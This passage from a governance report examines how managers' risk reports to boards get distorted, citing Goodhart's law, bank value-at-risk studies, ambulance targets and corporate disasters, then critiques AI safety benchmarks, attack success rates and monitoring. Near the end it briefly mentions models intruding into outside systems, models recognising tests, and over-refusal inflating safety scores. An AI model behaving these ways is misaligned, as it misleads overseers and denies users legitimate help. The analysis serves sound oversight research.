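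Adams and Ferreira prove their result in a theoretical model and do not measure how real chief executives behave. Toner's account of OpenAI fits the model, because a board willing to dismiss the chief executive learned important things late, but a disorganised company would produce the same pattern. The safest lesson for a board is that independence alone may lead management to tell it less.

### Goodhart's law

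In all these models, somebody knows the truth and decides how much of it to pass on. But a number can also lose its meaning while everybody reports it honestly. The British economist Charles Goodhart reached this conclusion from monetary policy. According to Bevan and Hood, the UK government tried to control inflation in the 1980s by setting targets for the money supply, and the statistical relationship it relied on broke down. *Goodhart's law* is the general principle that a regularity in past data tends to collapse when somebody uses it for control, because people behave differently once they know what the data are for.

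*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways this happens, each of which has a counterpart in reports on AI.

The *regressional* variant comes from noise. Every measurement is partly luck, so picking the best score also tends to pick good luck. Suppose engineers build 20 versions of the agent, all with a true attack success rate of 3%, and try 500 attacks on each. About 15 attacks will succeed against a typical version, but only about eight against the luckiest. The managers choose that version and report 1.6%, which is under the board's 2% limit. New attacks on it would still succeed about 3% of the time.

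The *extremal* variant appears when people push a measure beyond the range in which it was studied. For example, a stricter privacy filter on the agent goes with fewer leaks across the filter's usual settings. But if managers make the filter so strict that the agent refuses most questions about accounts, customers phone a call centre instead, in numbers the earlier data did not include, and hurried staff there may skip the identity checks.

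In the *causal* variant of Goodhart's law, the measure and the goal move together without one causing the other. Teams that finish their safety paperwork on time may have fewer incidents because careful teams are better at avoiding incidents as well as at meeting deadlines. When the board demands that every team complete the forms, careless teams fill them in and have as many incidents as before.

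In the *adversarial* variant, people with their own aims learn which measure matters and arrange to score well on it. A product team that wants to launch in spring could schedule the privacy test for the week before engineers connect the agent to the live account database.

Only the adversarial variant requires bad faith. Directors who look for dishonest managers may therefore miss the part luck played in the 1.6% figure, which would mislead them just as badly as dishonesty.

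### Banks that are short of capital

Nobody has measured how much managers understate risk in their AI reports to boards. The best measurements of this kind of understatement come from banking, where later events can show what an honest figure would have been.

Large banks estimate their trading risk with *value at risk*, the kind of model behind JPMorgan's trading losses of 2012. A one-day value at risk of $50 million at the 99% level means the bank expects to lose more than $50 million on only one trading day in 100. Regulators use the bank's own estimate to decide how much capital it must hold against trading losses, so a lower estimate saves money immediately, while any penalty for underestimating comes later. Regulators count the *breaches*, the days on which losses exceeded the estimate, and if there are five or more in a year, they raise the multiplier that turns the estimate into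 a capital requirement.

*The Strategic Under-Reporting of Bank Risk* (Begley, Purnanandam and Zheng, 2017) uses 497 quarterly observations from the public filings of 16 large commercial banks in the United States, Canada and Europe between 2002 and 2013. The filings gave the banks' value-at-risk estimates and the number of breaches, which are days when losses exceeded the estimate. An accurate 99% model should produce about 0.63 breaches a quarter. The banks averaged 0.54 over the whole period, which would make their models look sound. But the average was 0.09 from 2002 to 2006 and 1.52 from 2007 to 2009, during the financial crisis.

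Markets swung wildly in those years, so some extra breaches would have occurred anyway. Begley and colleagues therefore compared each bank with its own usual record and with other banks in the same quarter. When a bank's equity, the shareholders' money that absorbs losses, was one standard deviation lower at the start of a quarter, the bank had 1.17 more breaches during it, an increase of more than twice the average number. Extra risk-taking can't easily explain the result, because an honest estimate rises with the risk, so breaches are still expected on only one day in 100.

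A rival explanation is that a bank's models get worse at the same time as its finances do. To test this, Begley and colleagues compared banks on either side of a regulatory threshold. Four breaches in a year bring no penalty, but five bring closer scrutiny and a higher multiplier. A bank just below the threshold has a strong reason to avoid another breach, while one just above it already faces much of the penalty and has less to lose by understating risk. Banks just above the threshold had almost five times as many breaches in the next quarter as banks just below it. The comparison assumes that the quality of a bank's model does not change abruptly at the threshold. With only 16 banks, few observations can fall close to it, so the size of the jump is less certain than its direction.

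The study also suggests how the banks did it. Value at risk normally rises after markets have been volatile, but the estimates of banks short of equity rose less. Their modellers could have achieved this without inventing a number, by choosing how much past volatility to include. The incentive to understate risk was substantial, because in 2008 these banks needed to hold an average of about $1.7 billion in capital against trading risk, equivalent to roughly half of their dividends for the year. The pattern was stronger at banks with larger trading businesses, after a bank's share price had fallen, and when the whole financial system was under stress.

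Large loans shared by several banks provide a different test, because each bank makes its own estimate of the chance that the borrower will default. *Banks' Incentives and the Quality of Internal Risk Models* (Plosser and Santos, 2014) used confidential US supervisory data on 14,870 such loans from 2010 to 2013 to compare 15 banks' estimates with the median estimate for the same loan in the same quarter. One bank's estimates were on average 25% below the median, and another's were 69% above it.

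Banks with less capital reported lower risk. For each percentage point less in a bank's main capital ratio, its estimates of the chance of default were about 0.07 percentage points lower. Across whole loan portfolios, banks with little capital gave estimates as much as one percentage point lower than banks with plenty, compared with an average estimate of 2.5%. A gap that large could improve a typical portfolio's capital ratio by as much as a third. The bias was greater for large and risky loans, where it saved the most capital, and for loans to private companies, about which outsiders know less and a bank has more freedom to choose an estimate.

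Plosser and Santos found that the link remained when they compared each bank with itself over time, so a lasting, more relaxed attitude to risk at banks with little capital can't explain it. Those banks' estimates also explained less of the variation in the interest rates they charged, as if lenders had left some of what they knew out of the reported figure. The published version, *Banks' Incentives and Inconsistent Risk Models* (2018), keeps these main findings.

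The loan study compares banks' estimates with one another, not with actual defaults, so it can't show whose were right. Both studies cover figures that banks gave to regulators or the public, and neither shows what directors saw or who in the bank chose the lower number. They are still relevant to boards, because when a bank allocates capital among its departments, each department head has the same reason to report less risk. The size of the effect is harder to apply to an AI company, which has no rule that converts a reported risk into a sum of money.

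### Hospitals and ambulances that fear a bad rating

The managers of English hospital and ambulance trusts had their jobs and reputations at stake, rather than capital. Ambulance services throughout the United Kingdom had the same target of 75% within eight minutes, but only England ranked them publicly on it, so the star ratings described earlier allow a comparison that the banks do not.

English ambulance services were expected to reach 75% of the most urgent calls within eight minutes. Bevan and Hamblin (2009), in *Hitting and missing targets by ambulance services for emergency calls*, found that three of 32 services met this target in the year to March 2001, before the ratings covered them. Four years later, 26 of 31 met it. The other UK countries missed the target by large margins, and the Welsh government lowered its own requirement to 65% and then 60%. English services improved only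 on the calls the ratings targeted. For less urgent calls, which had no eight-minute target, only one service reached 75% within eight minutes, both before and after the ratings.

A third of ambulance trusts "corrected" their response times, so some of the English improvement was false. Other checks found less gaming. In 2002, auditors examined waiting-time figures at 41 trusts and found reporting errors in 19 but evidence of deliberate misreporting in only three. An earlier national audit found that nine trusts had improperly adjusted their waiting lists, affecting nearly 6,000 patient records, and five of those cases came to light only after outsiders applied pressure. Bevan and Hood put the share of organisations that gamed their figures at 7% to 33%, depending on the study. These percentages cover only what a few inspections caught, so they can't show how much of the rise from three services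 to 26 was real.

Bevan and Hood also describe two less obvious forms of gaming, both familiar from Soviet planning. In the first, planners base next year's target on this year's result, so managers learn not to do too well. One economist said that a wise director "fulfils the plan 105 per cent, but never 125 per cent". A team that could cut the agent's attack success rate to 0.5% might stop at 1.8%, for fear that the board would tighten its limit. In the second, results crowd towards the target. English ambulance trusts tended to reach 75% without going far beyond it, and there were strong allegations that some moved their depots from the countryside into towns, where calls are easier to reach in time. Both forms leave the company less safe than it could be, even though the reported figure is true.

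How many managers behave like this depends partly on what happens to the honest ones. St George's, a London hospital trust, twice drew attention to poor results in its own heart and lung transplant programme and chose to suspend the work. Bevan and Hood call such organisations "saints" and fear that pressure reduces their number, because managers who report honestly see others get better ratings for worse work. They can't say how common each type of organisation was, but think the ratings probably moved some towards gaming.

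The people at the top can benefit from flattering figures too. The officials who supervised Soviet factories depended on the same success indicators as the factory managers, so they tolerated or even encouraged gaming. Bevan and Hood raise the possibility that the British government had a similar reason for not auditing its waiting times. The same applies to directors, because their reputations rise with the company's and they may face awkward questions if the record shows they were warned. A board can therefore fail to ask for reliable figures even when no manager is preventing it.

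Removing the pressure that leads to gaming is unattractive because it can also weaken the incentive to improve. Scotland designed its published reports on hospital outcomes to avoid damaging reputations, and evaluators found that hospital staff and boards rarely used them. Bevan and Hamblin also describe an experiment with 24 Wisconsin hospitals, in which researchers published some hospitals' safety results, sent others' results privately to their managers and gave the rest no report. The hospitals with published results made much greater efforts to improve. They conclude that people are unlikely to take a measure seriously if nobody has a reason to game it, and that any system strong enough to change behaviour needs protection against gaming from the start.

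### When bending is most likely

Banks and hospitals distorted their figures most when an accurate figure would have hurt them immediately and any penalty for a false one would come later or might never come. Distortion was also easier when the figure depended on judgement, as with loans to private companies or the decision to log a call as life-threatening. The models include two further conditions: the board can't tell whether a figure exists, and managers want a much weaker response than the board would choose.

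AI companies have room for judgement because neither the White House accord nor the developers' own policies precisely define their key terms. Boards will also often be unsure whether a figure exists, because few seem to have told managers which AI metrics to report.

How long a false figure goes undetected depends on the risk. A bank learns within months whether its value at risk is too low, because each quarter gives it about 63 trading days of results to compare with the estimate. The customer-service agent handles so many conversations that an outsider could quickly check its reported leak rate. There is no comparable stream of results for checking the estimated chance that a model helps somebody build a biological weapon. If AI managers behave like bankers, directors should expect them to understate risk most in estimates of rare disasters, where a mistake matters most.

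The motive is less certain. A bad test result could delay an AI manager's launch, or reduce their bonus if pay depends on it, but many developers' policies don't firmly commit them to pause after one. If a bad result triggers nothing, managers have little reason to hide it. Firmer limits would make the indicators more useful but also more tempting to game, as happened with the star ratings in England.

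Two other conditions are only presumed to hold. The first is that chief executives of AI companies tell tough boards less, and the public evidence for this is mainly the disputed history of OpenAI. The second is that managers shade their reports more under stress, for example when a rival is about to release a stronger model or the company is running out of money. Testing the second would require a study like that of Begley and colleagues, comparing AI companies' risk forecasts with later incidents, and nobody has done one.

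There is also some evidence of candour, since three developers disclosed their models' embarrassing intrusions into outside systems. By Grossman and Milgrom's argument, this may reveal little about the rest of a board pack, because silence was risky when the owners of those systems could have discovered the intrusions and made them public. A manager who calls the remaining risk "moderate" does not face that danger of exposure.

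## How did risk reports fail before past disasters?

After a disaster, investigators can compare a company's files with what its directors received, and so test reassurances that nobody could check at the time. They have done this for JPMorgan's 2012 trading losses, the 2023 collapse of Silicon Valley Bank, Wells Fargo's fake accounts, the 2005 explosion at BP's Texas City refinery and the two crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX. Not all of the investigators were neutral. JPMorgan and Wells Fargo published reports on themselves, the Federal Reserve reviewed a bank it had supervised, and much of what is public about Boeing's board comes from shareholders who were suing it.

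### JPMorgan's new model

JPMorgan's chief investment office was supposed to invest the bank's spare cash at low risk. In the first nine months of 2012 it lost more than $6.2 billion on credit derivatives, contracts whose value depends on how likely companies are to repay their debts. The positions were so big that the trader behind them, Bruno Iksil, was nicknamed the "London Whale", according to Financial Advisor, a trade magazine.

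The bank measured the office's risk by its value at risk, which it defined as the loss it expected to exceed on only one trading day in 20. In January 2012 the office's trades helped push the whole bank over its value-at-risk limit for four days in a row, and the chief executive, Jamie Dimon, approved a temporary increase in the limit. At the end of that month the office switched to a new model. A US Senate subcommittee that investigated the losses found that the switch cut the office's value at risk from $132 million to $66 million without any change in its trades. By the end of March the traders had tripled the net amount of debt that the portfolio's contracts covered, from $51 billion to $157 billion.

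Part of the fall came from a spreadsheet error. The bank's reviewers found that staff ran the new model by copying and pasting data into Excel, and that one formula divided by the sum of two numbers instead of their average. If the price of insuring a company's debt rises from 100 to 110, dividing the rise by the average, 105, gives a move of 9.5%, while dividing it by the sum, 210, gives 4.8%. The reviewers thought the error had probably halved the volatility in the model. The person who built the model had never built one before, and the bank admitted that its check of the model was inadequate.

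Nobody has shown that anyone planted the error or commissioned the model to hide risk. But people had less reason to look for this error, which ended an awkward breach, than for one that doubled the figure. Honest mistakes can therefore combine to make a report look better than it should, because people search harder for the ones that hurt them.

The office had other limits and kept breaking them. The Senate subcommittee counted more than 330 breaches of limits and warning levels between January and April. By the middle of April the portfolio's sensitivity to small changes in the price of debt insurance was more than ten times the permitted level. Managers raised limits, blamed the measures or did nothing. In February the bank calculated a separate measure for its regulators, which showed a possible loss of $6.3 billion over a year. A senior risk manager in the office dismissed it as "garbage".

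Traders and the office's own risk staff knew about these breaches, and Dimon knew about the one in January, but the directors did not hear how serious the position was. A committee of the board later concluded that managers had failed to raise the dangers with the board's risk committee, which therefore had no chance to deal with them. In 2013 the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US markets regulator, also faulted senior managers for not telling the board's audit committee what they knew about weak controls in the office before the bank filed its quarterly report in May 2012. In that report the bank went back to the old model and restated the office's average value at risk for the first quarter as $129 million, up from the $67 million it had published four weeks earlier.

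JPMorgan Chase's *Form 8-K* (2013), a notice to investors, lists the changes the board's committee wanted. The committee asked for more systematic reports on model approvals and on managers' responses to serious breaches. It also wanted the risk committee to agree to any hiring or firing of the chief risk officer. If directors had seen the old and new figures side by side in January, they could at least have asked why the risk figure had halved while the trades stayed the same.

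Some outsiders thought this review spared the directors. Fortune (2013) quoted Michael Pryce-Jones of Change to Win, a shareholder group, who argued that the risk committee deserved the same criticism as the bank's former head of risk. A committee that asks only whether managers passed on bad news will tend to find that they didn't, and may not ask why directors were content with the information they had.

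### Silicon Valley Bank's patient depositors

Silicon Valley Bank changed an assumption inside its model instead of replacing the model. The bank served technology start-ups, and its parent company tripled in size between 2019 and 2021 as investors poured money into those companies. The bank put much of the new money into long-term bonds backed by the government or its agencies. The bonds carried little risk of default, but their market value would fall if interest rates rose.

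Under accounting rules, a bank that intends to keep a bond until it matures can record it at cost and leave a fall in its market price off the balance sheet. The Federal Reserve's *Evolution of Silicon Valley Bank* reports that at the end of 2022 the company's main capital ratio was 12%, against an average of 10% for large banks. By that measure it looked safer than its peers, but it also had about $15 billion in unrecorded losses on bonds it held at cost, nearly as much as its shareholders' equity.

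Banks commonly measure this danger in two ways. One estimates how a change in interest rates would affect income over the next year or so. The other, the *economic value of equity*, estimates how it would affect the value of everything the bank owns minus everything it owes. A one-year income estimate leaves out most of the effect of bonds that will keep paying a low rate for ten years. The Federal Reserve's full review of the failure, published in April 2023, found that the bank had broken its limits on economic value of equity on and off since 2017.

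In April 2022, the bank's managers raised their estimate of how long customers would keep their deposits there, which made the risk from rising interest rates look smaller. For example, a hypothetical bank might have $100 of bonds, funded by $90 of deposits and $10 of shareholders' money. The bonds have a *duration* of six years (the real bank's equivalent figure was 6.2), which means that their value falls by about 6% when interest rates rise by one percentage point. If rates rise by two points, the bonds lose about $12.

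The same rise in interest rates makes the deposits more valuable to the bank, because it keeps paying little for money that would cost more elsewhere. If the deposits have a duration of two years, the gain is about $3.60, and the bank is $8.40 worse off overall. If managers change only their assumption about how long customers will keep their money there, and raise the duration to four years, the gain becomes $7.20 and the overall loss shrinks to $4.80. The reported loss then falls from 84% of the shareholders' money to 48%.

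The real bank had some basis for its opinion, since a consultant had studied its deposits, but the Federal Reserve's reviewers judged the change poorly supported. Most of the deposits were too new to have a history, and customers tend to move their money sooner when rates are rising quickly. The bank was also removing its hedges, the contracts that would have protected it against higher rates. American Banker's *Fed's Barr* relays the finding that managers focused on short-run profits and the risk that rates might fall. The bank failed its own tests of whether it could survive heavy withdrawals, and it had 31 open warnings from supervisors, triple the average for similar banks.

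Managers and supervisors knew about the warnings, but the updates the board received did not properly highlight the shortage of ready cash until November 2022. The bank had no chief risk officer for about eight months of that year. The Federal Reserve's review also blamed the directors for failing to hold managers to account for risks the directors did know about. The review criticised the Federal Reserve's own supervisors for acting too slowly, even though the Federal Reserve had an interest in making the bank's failings look worse than its own.

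On 8 March 2023 Silicon Valley Bank announced that it had sold $21 billion of bonds at an after-tax loss of $1.8 billion and needed new capital. Customers withdrew more than $40 billion the next day. The bank expected them to ask for over $100 billion more on 10 March, and regulators closed it that morning.

### BP's falling injury rates

At BP's Texas City refinery, the figures that senior people watched measured a different danger from the one that caused the 2005 explosion, so the reports failed without anyone needing to change a measure. On 23 March 2005, workers restarting a unit overfilled a tower with flammable liquid, which escaped, turned to vapour and exploded. The explosion killed 15 people and injured 180, according to the U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Refinery Explosion and Fire* (2007).

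Carolyn Merritt, the regulator's chair, explained in the Oil & Gas Journal's *CSB's final report cites 'broken safety culture' at BP* that BP judged its safety record by the number of injuries from causes such as slips, falls and vehicle accidents. Engineers distinguish preventing these injuries from *process safety*, which means keeping dangerous substances inside the pipes and tanks. Handrails and seat belts reduce injuries, but they do nothing about a corroded pipe or a broken alarm. In 2004 the site reported the lowest injury rate in its history, although three workers died there that year.

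A few weeks before the explosion, consultants who had surveyed more than 1,000 refinery workers reported an exceptional fear of a catastrophe. The refinery's manager had also shown senior executives a presentation on the site's history of deaths. It is unclear how much of this reached the directors. According to Claims Journal (2007), Merritt said that executives and the board "either did not get, or failed to respond to" process safety audits. A better report would have solved the problem of not getting the audits, but not the problem of failing to respond to them.

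The government's workplace safety agency might have corrected the company's mistake, but it relied on the same misleading number. It focused inspections on sites with high injury rates, and it had carried out only one planned process safety inspection at Texas City, in 1998, although the site had suffered several fatal accidents over 30 years, as CBS News reported.

Counting explosions would not have helped the directors either. A refinery with a 2% chance of a major explosion in any year will report none in 98 years out of 100. If neglect triples the chance to 6%, it will still report none in 94, so a director who looks at one year's count can hardly tell the two apart. The directors needed leading indicators, such as small leaks, overdue inspections and alarms that fail when tested. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board called on BP's executives to adopt new indicators, and on the company to appoint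 a director with expertise in process safety.

There is no sign that anyone at BP chose injury rates to mislead the board. Injury rates were easy to count and mattered in their own right. The hypothetical company with the customer-service agent could make the same mistake, also without meaning to mislead, if it reported complaints about rude or useless answers, which customers notice, but not the agent's growing access to accounts.

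### Wells Fargo's 230 dismissals

Wells Fargo's directors were given far too low a count of the employees fired for opening accounts that customers had not asked for. Branch staff had opened the accounts to meet sales targets. In May 2015, senior managers told the board that the bank had dismissed 230 employees for such violations, according to Fox News. The directors say they learned the true number, about 5,300 over five years, only when the authorities announced a $185 million penalty in September 2016, according to Fox Business' *Wells Claws Back $75 Million More From Ex-Executives*.

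The two figures come from different dates, so comparing them slightly overstates the error. If the bank dismissed people at an even pace, the total in May 2015 would have been around 4,000, and the directors would still have heard about roughly one dismissal in 17.

Wells Fargo's *Sales Practices Investigation Report* (2017) is the independent directors' own account. Four of them oversaw the investigation, and their lawyers conducted 100 interviews and searched more than 35 million documents. The directors put much of the blame on Carrie Tolstedt, the head of the branch business, who resisted scrutiny from inside and outside the unit and played down its problems in a report to the board in October 2015.

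Tolstedt later pleaded guilty to obstructing a government examination of the bank. According to prosecutors, a memo she helped prepare for the board's risk committee in May 2015 left out how many employees had been dismissed or had resigned while under investigation. It also left out that the unit investigated only a very small percentage of the employees whose activity looked suspicious. The second omission may have mattered more, because without that percentage a director could not tell whether dismissals were low because few employees were cheating or because the unit investigated so few of them.

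The same ambiguity seems to have misled the chief executive, John Stumpf, who had better figures than the board. In a 2015 email, he took comfort from the fact that only about 1% of staff lost their jobs each year for gaming the system, or about 1,000 people in a branch workforce of around 100,000. A reader who already believed the business was sound would take that figure as proof that the controls worked, but a doubter might suspect that many more employees were gaming the system without being caught.

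Governance adviser Eleanor Bloxham argued in *Here's How Wells Fargo's Board Of Directors Just Failed Customers* (2017) that the directors' investigation missed all three of its goals, which were to find the root causes, prevent a repeat and restore trust, largely because it ignored the board's own role. Her criticism is persuasive because the *Los Angeles Times* had described the sales pressure in December 2013, so by May 2015 the directors had an outside account to compare with the reassuring one. The shareholder adviser ISS recommended votes against 12 of the 15 directors.

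### Boeing's missing reports

Boeing's directors were not receiving regular safety figures, accurate or distorted, when two 737 MAX aircraft crashed, one in Indonesia in October 2018 and the other in Ethiopia in March 2019. The crashes killed 346 people. In both, flight-control software reacted to a false reading from a single sensor and repeatedly pushed the aircraft's nose down.

The best-known account of the board comes from the 2021 ruling that let shareholders sue the directors for neglecting their legal duty of oversight. According to the complaint, no board committee was responsible for aircraft safety, safety was not a regular agenda item, and no rule required managers to report on it. Managers' internal body for reviewing safety problems had no link to the board. Directors heard about safety when the chief executive chose to raise it, and they at first treated the first crash as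 a public relations problem. As with Blue Bell, no trial tested these allegations. The case settled for $237.5 million, and the directors admitted no wrongdoing.

Boeing employees below senior leadership had relevant information about the 737 MAX before its first crash. A congressional committee reported in 2020 that, in a 2012 simulator test, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to an unwanted activation of the plane's MCAS flight-control software and found the result catastrophic. In 2017, Boeing engineers discovered that an alert meant to warn pilots when the plane's two angle-of-attack sensors disagreed did not work on most 737 MAX planes. Boeing later said its senior leaders first heard about the alert problem after the 2018 crash in Indonesia.

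This is hard to call gaming because there was no number to improve. But the lack of a reporting channel protected managers as much as a flattering figure could have. Boeing's directors, like OpenAI's in the case of the test in India, could infer nothing from silence because they had no reason to expect a report. In 2019 Boeing set up a board committee for aerospace safety.

### Comparing the five

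Most of the companies failed in more than one way.

| Case | Wrong quantity | Changed measure | Filtered news | Ignored breach | No channel |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| JPMorgan, 2012 | | New model halved value at risk | Managers did not take the danger to the risk committee | More than 330 in four months | |
| Silicon Valley Bank, 2022–23 | Short-run income got more attention than long-run value | Managers assumed that deposits would stay longer | Updates played down the shortage of cash until late 2022 | Long-term limit broken on and off from 2017; 31 open warnings | |
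| Wells Fargo, 2015 | Dismissals, with no figure for how many suspicious cases the bank investigated | | Managers reported 230 dismissals out of thousands | | |
| BP Texas City, 2005 | Injuries to individuals in place of process safety | | Audits either did not reach the board or got no response | | |
| Boeing 737 MAX, 2018–19 | | | Directors heard what the chief executive chose to tell them | | No committee, agenda item or required report |

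Only JPMorgan and Silicon Valley Bank, the two banks with numerical limits, changed their measures, which fits the evidence from England that firm limits tempt managers to game them. Both could cite a modelling exercise that justified the new figure, so a board can't assume a change is harmless just because it has a technical reason.

Bad news stopped moving up in all five companies, but at different levels. At Texas City, the workers and the refinery's manager were worried, and at least some senior executives had heard why. At JPMorgan and Wells Fargo, the chief executives knew some of what the directors did not. Asking them more questions would have helped only if they had answered frankly.

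### The hindsight objection

These cases cannot show that poor risk reports lead to disaster, because investigators looked into the companies only after something had gone badly wrong. A bank that changed its assumptions about deposits and prospered would not have faced an inquiry.

Inquiries that examine only failed companies cannot show whether poor risk reports are linked to failure. In a hypothetical group of 1,000 companies, ten fail, and inquiries find that nine of the ten had poor reports. If 90% of the survivors also had poor reports, the failure rate is 1% whether a company's reports are good or bad, and the inquiries have found only that most companies report badly. If only 30% of the survivors had poor reports, companies with poor reports failed about twenty times as often as the others (2.9% against 0.14%). Even then, 97% of the companies with poor reports survived.

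Knowing how events ended also changes how people judge what came before. In 1975 the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff gave people accounts of little-known historical events, and those who were told how an event ended thought that ending had been more likely than the others did. In a 1991 experiment, 112 anaesthetists judged the quality of care in medical cases. When the researchers changed the patient's injury from temporary to permanent but left the care the same, the share of "appropriate" ratings fell by 31 percentage points.

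The $6.3 billion estimate that a JPMorgan manager called garbage was close to the actual loss of $6.2 billion partly by luck. It described a loss so extreme that the bank should exceed it in only one year in 1,000, and was not a forecast. Limit breaches are also hard to interpret in hindsight, because nobody has published a count of them at trading desks that made money that spring.

The Federal Reserve criticised Silicon Valley Bank for concentrating on earnings when it assessed interest-rate risk, but this habit seems to have been common among banks that survived. *Hear no EVE, see no EVE*, an article in the trade publication Risk.net, found that most US banks' public disclosures on interest-rate risk still concentrated on earnings alone after the collapse. Public disclosures are not board papers, but this evidence somewhat weakens the usual explanation for the bank's failure.

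In *Rushing to Judgment and the Banking Crisis of 2023*, Kelly and Rose (2025) examined the two figures that most accounts of the crisis blame, which are deposits too large for government insurance to cover and unrecorded losses on bonds. Those figures would have flagged only some of the banks that suffered runs, along with several that had none. The bond losses had been high for several quarters and were falling by March 2023. The six worst-hit banks had all built their business around venture capital or cryptocurrency, two industries that had shrunk sharply in 2022. One of them, Silvergate, had lost about half its deposits within days of the collapse of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, four months before Silicon Valley Bank failed.

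If Kelly and Rose are right, a perfect figure for interest-rate risk would have shown the directors a real weakness but not which banks would fail. The directors would have learned more from an indicator of their customers' health, the kind of early sign that Beasley and colleagues recommend. Yet Kelly and Rose chose their explanation after the event, to fit six banks. A director in 2021 would have seen a booming industry and record growth. Even on 1 March 2023, nine days before the bank closed, 23 of the 24 analysts in the Federal Reserve's tally rated its shares "buy" or "hold". Some investors did see trouble, though. Short sellers, who profit when a share falls, had been increasing their bets against the bank since April 2022.

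The objection weakens claims about prediction much more than the claim that the reports were misleading, because that claim can be checked without a disaster. In May 2015, Wells Fargo's personnel records already contained the number of dismissals. JPMorgan's formula was wrong when the bank approved it, and would have been wrong even if the trades had made money.

BP provides the clearest evidence because investigators also examined refineries that had not exploded. After the explosion, BP funded an independent panel, led by former US secretary of state James Baker, which found "material deficiencies" in safety across all five of its US refineries. Four of them had suffered no comparable disaster, so the deficiencies did not make an explosion inevitable, but they were real, and good injury rates had not revealed them. Silicon Valley Bank's deposit assumption is the hardest of the five cases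 to judge without hindsight, since a sensible person could have believed the consultant's study before the withdrawals began.

Better reports might not have prevented the disasters. Silicon Valley Bank's directors did not act on everything they knew. JPMorgan's chief executive knew that the bank had broken its limit and raised the limit. Regulators had much of the information in both cases but moved slowly. The five cases show how reports can hide danger, but not how often this happens. The studies of understated risk at large banks are better evidence of frequency because they include many banks that never failed.

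Past disasters give boards enough reason to ask managers to explain every change of method or to state how many suspicious cases they investigated. These requests take little effort, so they are worth making even if only a few companies have something to hide. The same evidence gives much weaker support for an expensive new measurement system on the grounds that it would have predicted the last disaster.

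### Where AI systems differ

JPMorgan's office changed its model once, and investigators could date the change and recalculate the old figure. An AI system changes far more often. A company that rents its model from a supplier may get a new version several times a year, while its own staff rewrite the instructions, add filters and connect the system to more tools. The testers may also replace their attacks. Suppose the customer-service agent's attack success rate falls from 3% to 1.5% in a quarter when all of this happened. The agent may be safer or the new attacks may be weaker, and the board would see the same figures either way. Because AI systems change so often, a self-serving change to the measurement would attract less attention than it would in a bank.

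Speed also shortens the time directors have to react. Texas City's problems built up over decades. JPMorgan's losses grew over several months, and a board that met quarterly might have had one chance to intervene. If a new version of the invented agent goes live the day after a quarterly meeting and raises the rate of leaks from one conversation in 10,000 to five, it will expose the details of about 3,000 customers by the next meeting, compared with 600 under the old version. A threshold that leads to action only after the board has read the report would be too late to prevent this. Managers need authority to withdraw the new version at once and a duty to tell the directors that they did.

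AI's short history makes it harder to choose indicators. Refinery engineers learned from decades of accidents that small leaks and failed alarms come before explosions, but AI companies have no equivalent record. The closest thing to an inquiry into an AI company's board is WilmerHale's review of OpenAI, and only a summary of it is public. An AI company that copies its indicators from other industries may therefore repeat BP's error of counting what is familiar.

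In other ways AI is easier to investigate. Nobody can refill the tower at Texas City to see how often it would overflow, but a company that keeps old versions of its agent can run the same 500 attacks on each of them. If it stores the agent's conversations, it can also count leaks that nobody noticed at the time, including in systems that have never caused an incident. A company with 40 systems could then make a comparison that disaster inquiries cannot. It could check whether the systems that later leaked data had worse readings beforehand than those that did not, and drop the indicators that did not differ between the two groups. This would let it learn which indicators are useful without waiting for a catastrophe, though the test would be weak at first because there would be few leaks, and customers' privacy would limit what the company could keep.

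## What do safety measurements of an AI system tell a board?

Rerunning the same 500 attacks on every stored version of the customer-service agent would show whether it is getting better at resisting those attacks. The directors want to know something much broader, whether customers' details are safe, and they have to infer the answer from narrow measurements. Companies take five kinds of measurement of a single AI system. Each is a fraction, and directors often learn more by asking about the denominator than about the numerator.

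| Measurement | Numerator | Denominator | How it can improve while the system gets no safer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark score | Test questions the model handles acceptably | All questions in the test | The model becomes more capable in general, or refuses more of everything |
| Attack success rate | Attacks that a judge marks as successful | Attacks tried, or goals the attackers pursued | Testers make fewer attempts at each goal, or reuse old attacks |
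| Pre-release test | Dangerous tasks the model completes, or runs in which it misbehaves | Tasks or runs attempted | Testers miss what the model can do, or the model recognises the test |
| Production monitoring | Conversations or actions that a monitor flags | Conversations or actions the monitor examines | The monitor misses more |
| Incident or outcome rate | Confirmed harms | Conversations, customers or miles | Staff confirm fewer harms, or low-risk use grows |

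### Benchmark scores

A *benchmark* is a fixed set of test questions with a rule for scoring the answers. Developers publish benchmark scores in a *system card*, a document that describes a new model's tests and safeguards. In psychology, a *construct* is the attribute that a test is meant to measure. *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (2026) explains that a score loses *construct validity* when it no longer tracks its construct.

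Many safety benchmarks track general ability. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) combined 26 chat models' results on 12 tests of knowledge and reasoning into one capability score for each model. They checked whether safety benchmarks ranked the models in the same order. On MT-Bench, which tests how well a model's answers match human preferences, the correlation with capability was 0.79, where 1 means an identical order and 0 means no relation. That was higher than the average correlation among the ability tests themselves, which was 0.68. Ren and colleagues call it *safetywashing* to present such gains in ability as progress on safety.

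An improvement in a safety score that correlates with ability can still be real, because a more capable agent may confuse two customers' accounts less often. But a director can't credit the improvement to the safety team, and greater ability also makes a model more useful to criminals.

The models in that study are long out of date, but later work found similar problems and some new ones. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks. Two benchmarks that both measure bias should rank models in a similar order. Rankings usually agreed among capability benchmarks with the same label, but among safety benchmarks for refusal, bias or the detection of unsafe content, the correlations were often near zero or negative. They caution that this may not mean the tests are bad, since the word "bias" could cover several different things. A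 score of "bias: 92%" in a board pack means little without the name of the test.

They also found that BBQ, a bias benchmark, ranked models more like a reasoning test than like other bias tests. A typical BBQ question describes a man and a woman who go to the gym together and asks which of them is strong. The right answer is that nobody can tell. A model can wrongly choose the man because it is biased or because it reasons poorly. Developers of recent commercial models often report accuracy on BBQ as their only measure of bias.

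Another result is that models that were better at refusing harmful requests tended to be worse at answering harmless ones. An over-strict privacy filter would therefore raise the customer-service agent's refusal score. Directors who see either that score or the share of harmless requests the agent answers should also see the other.

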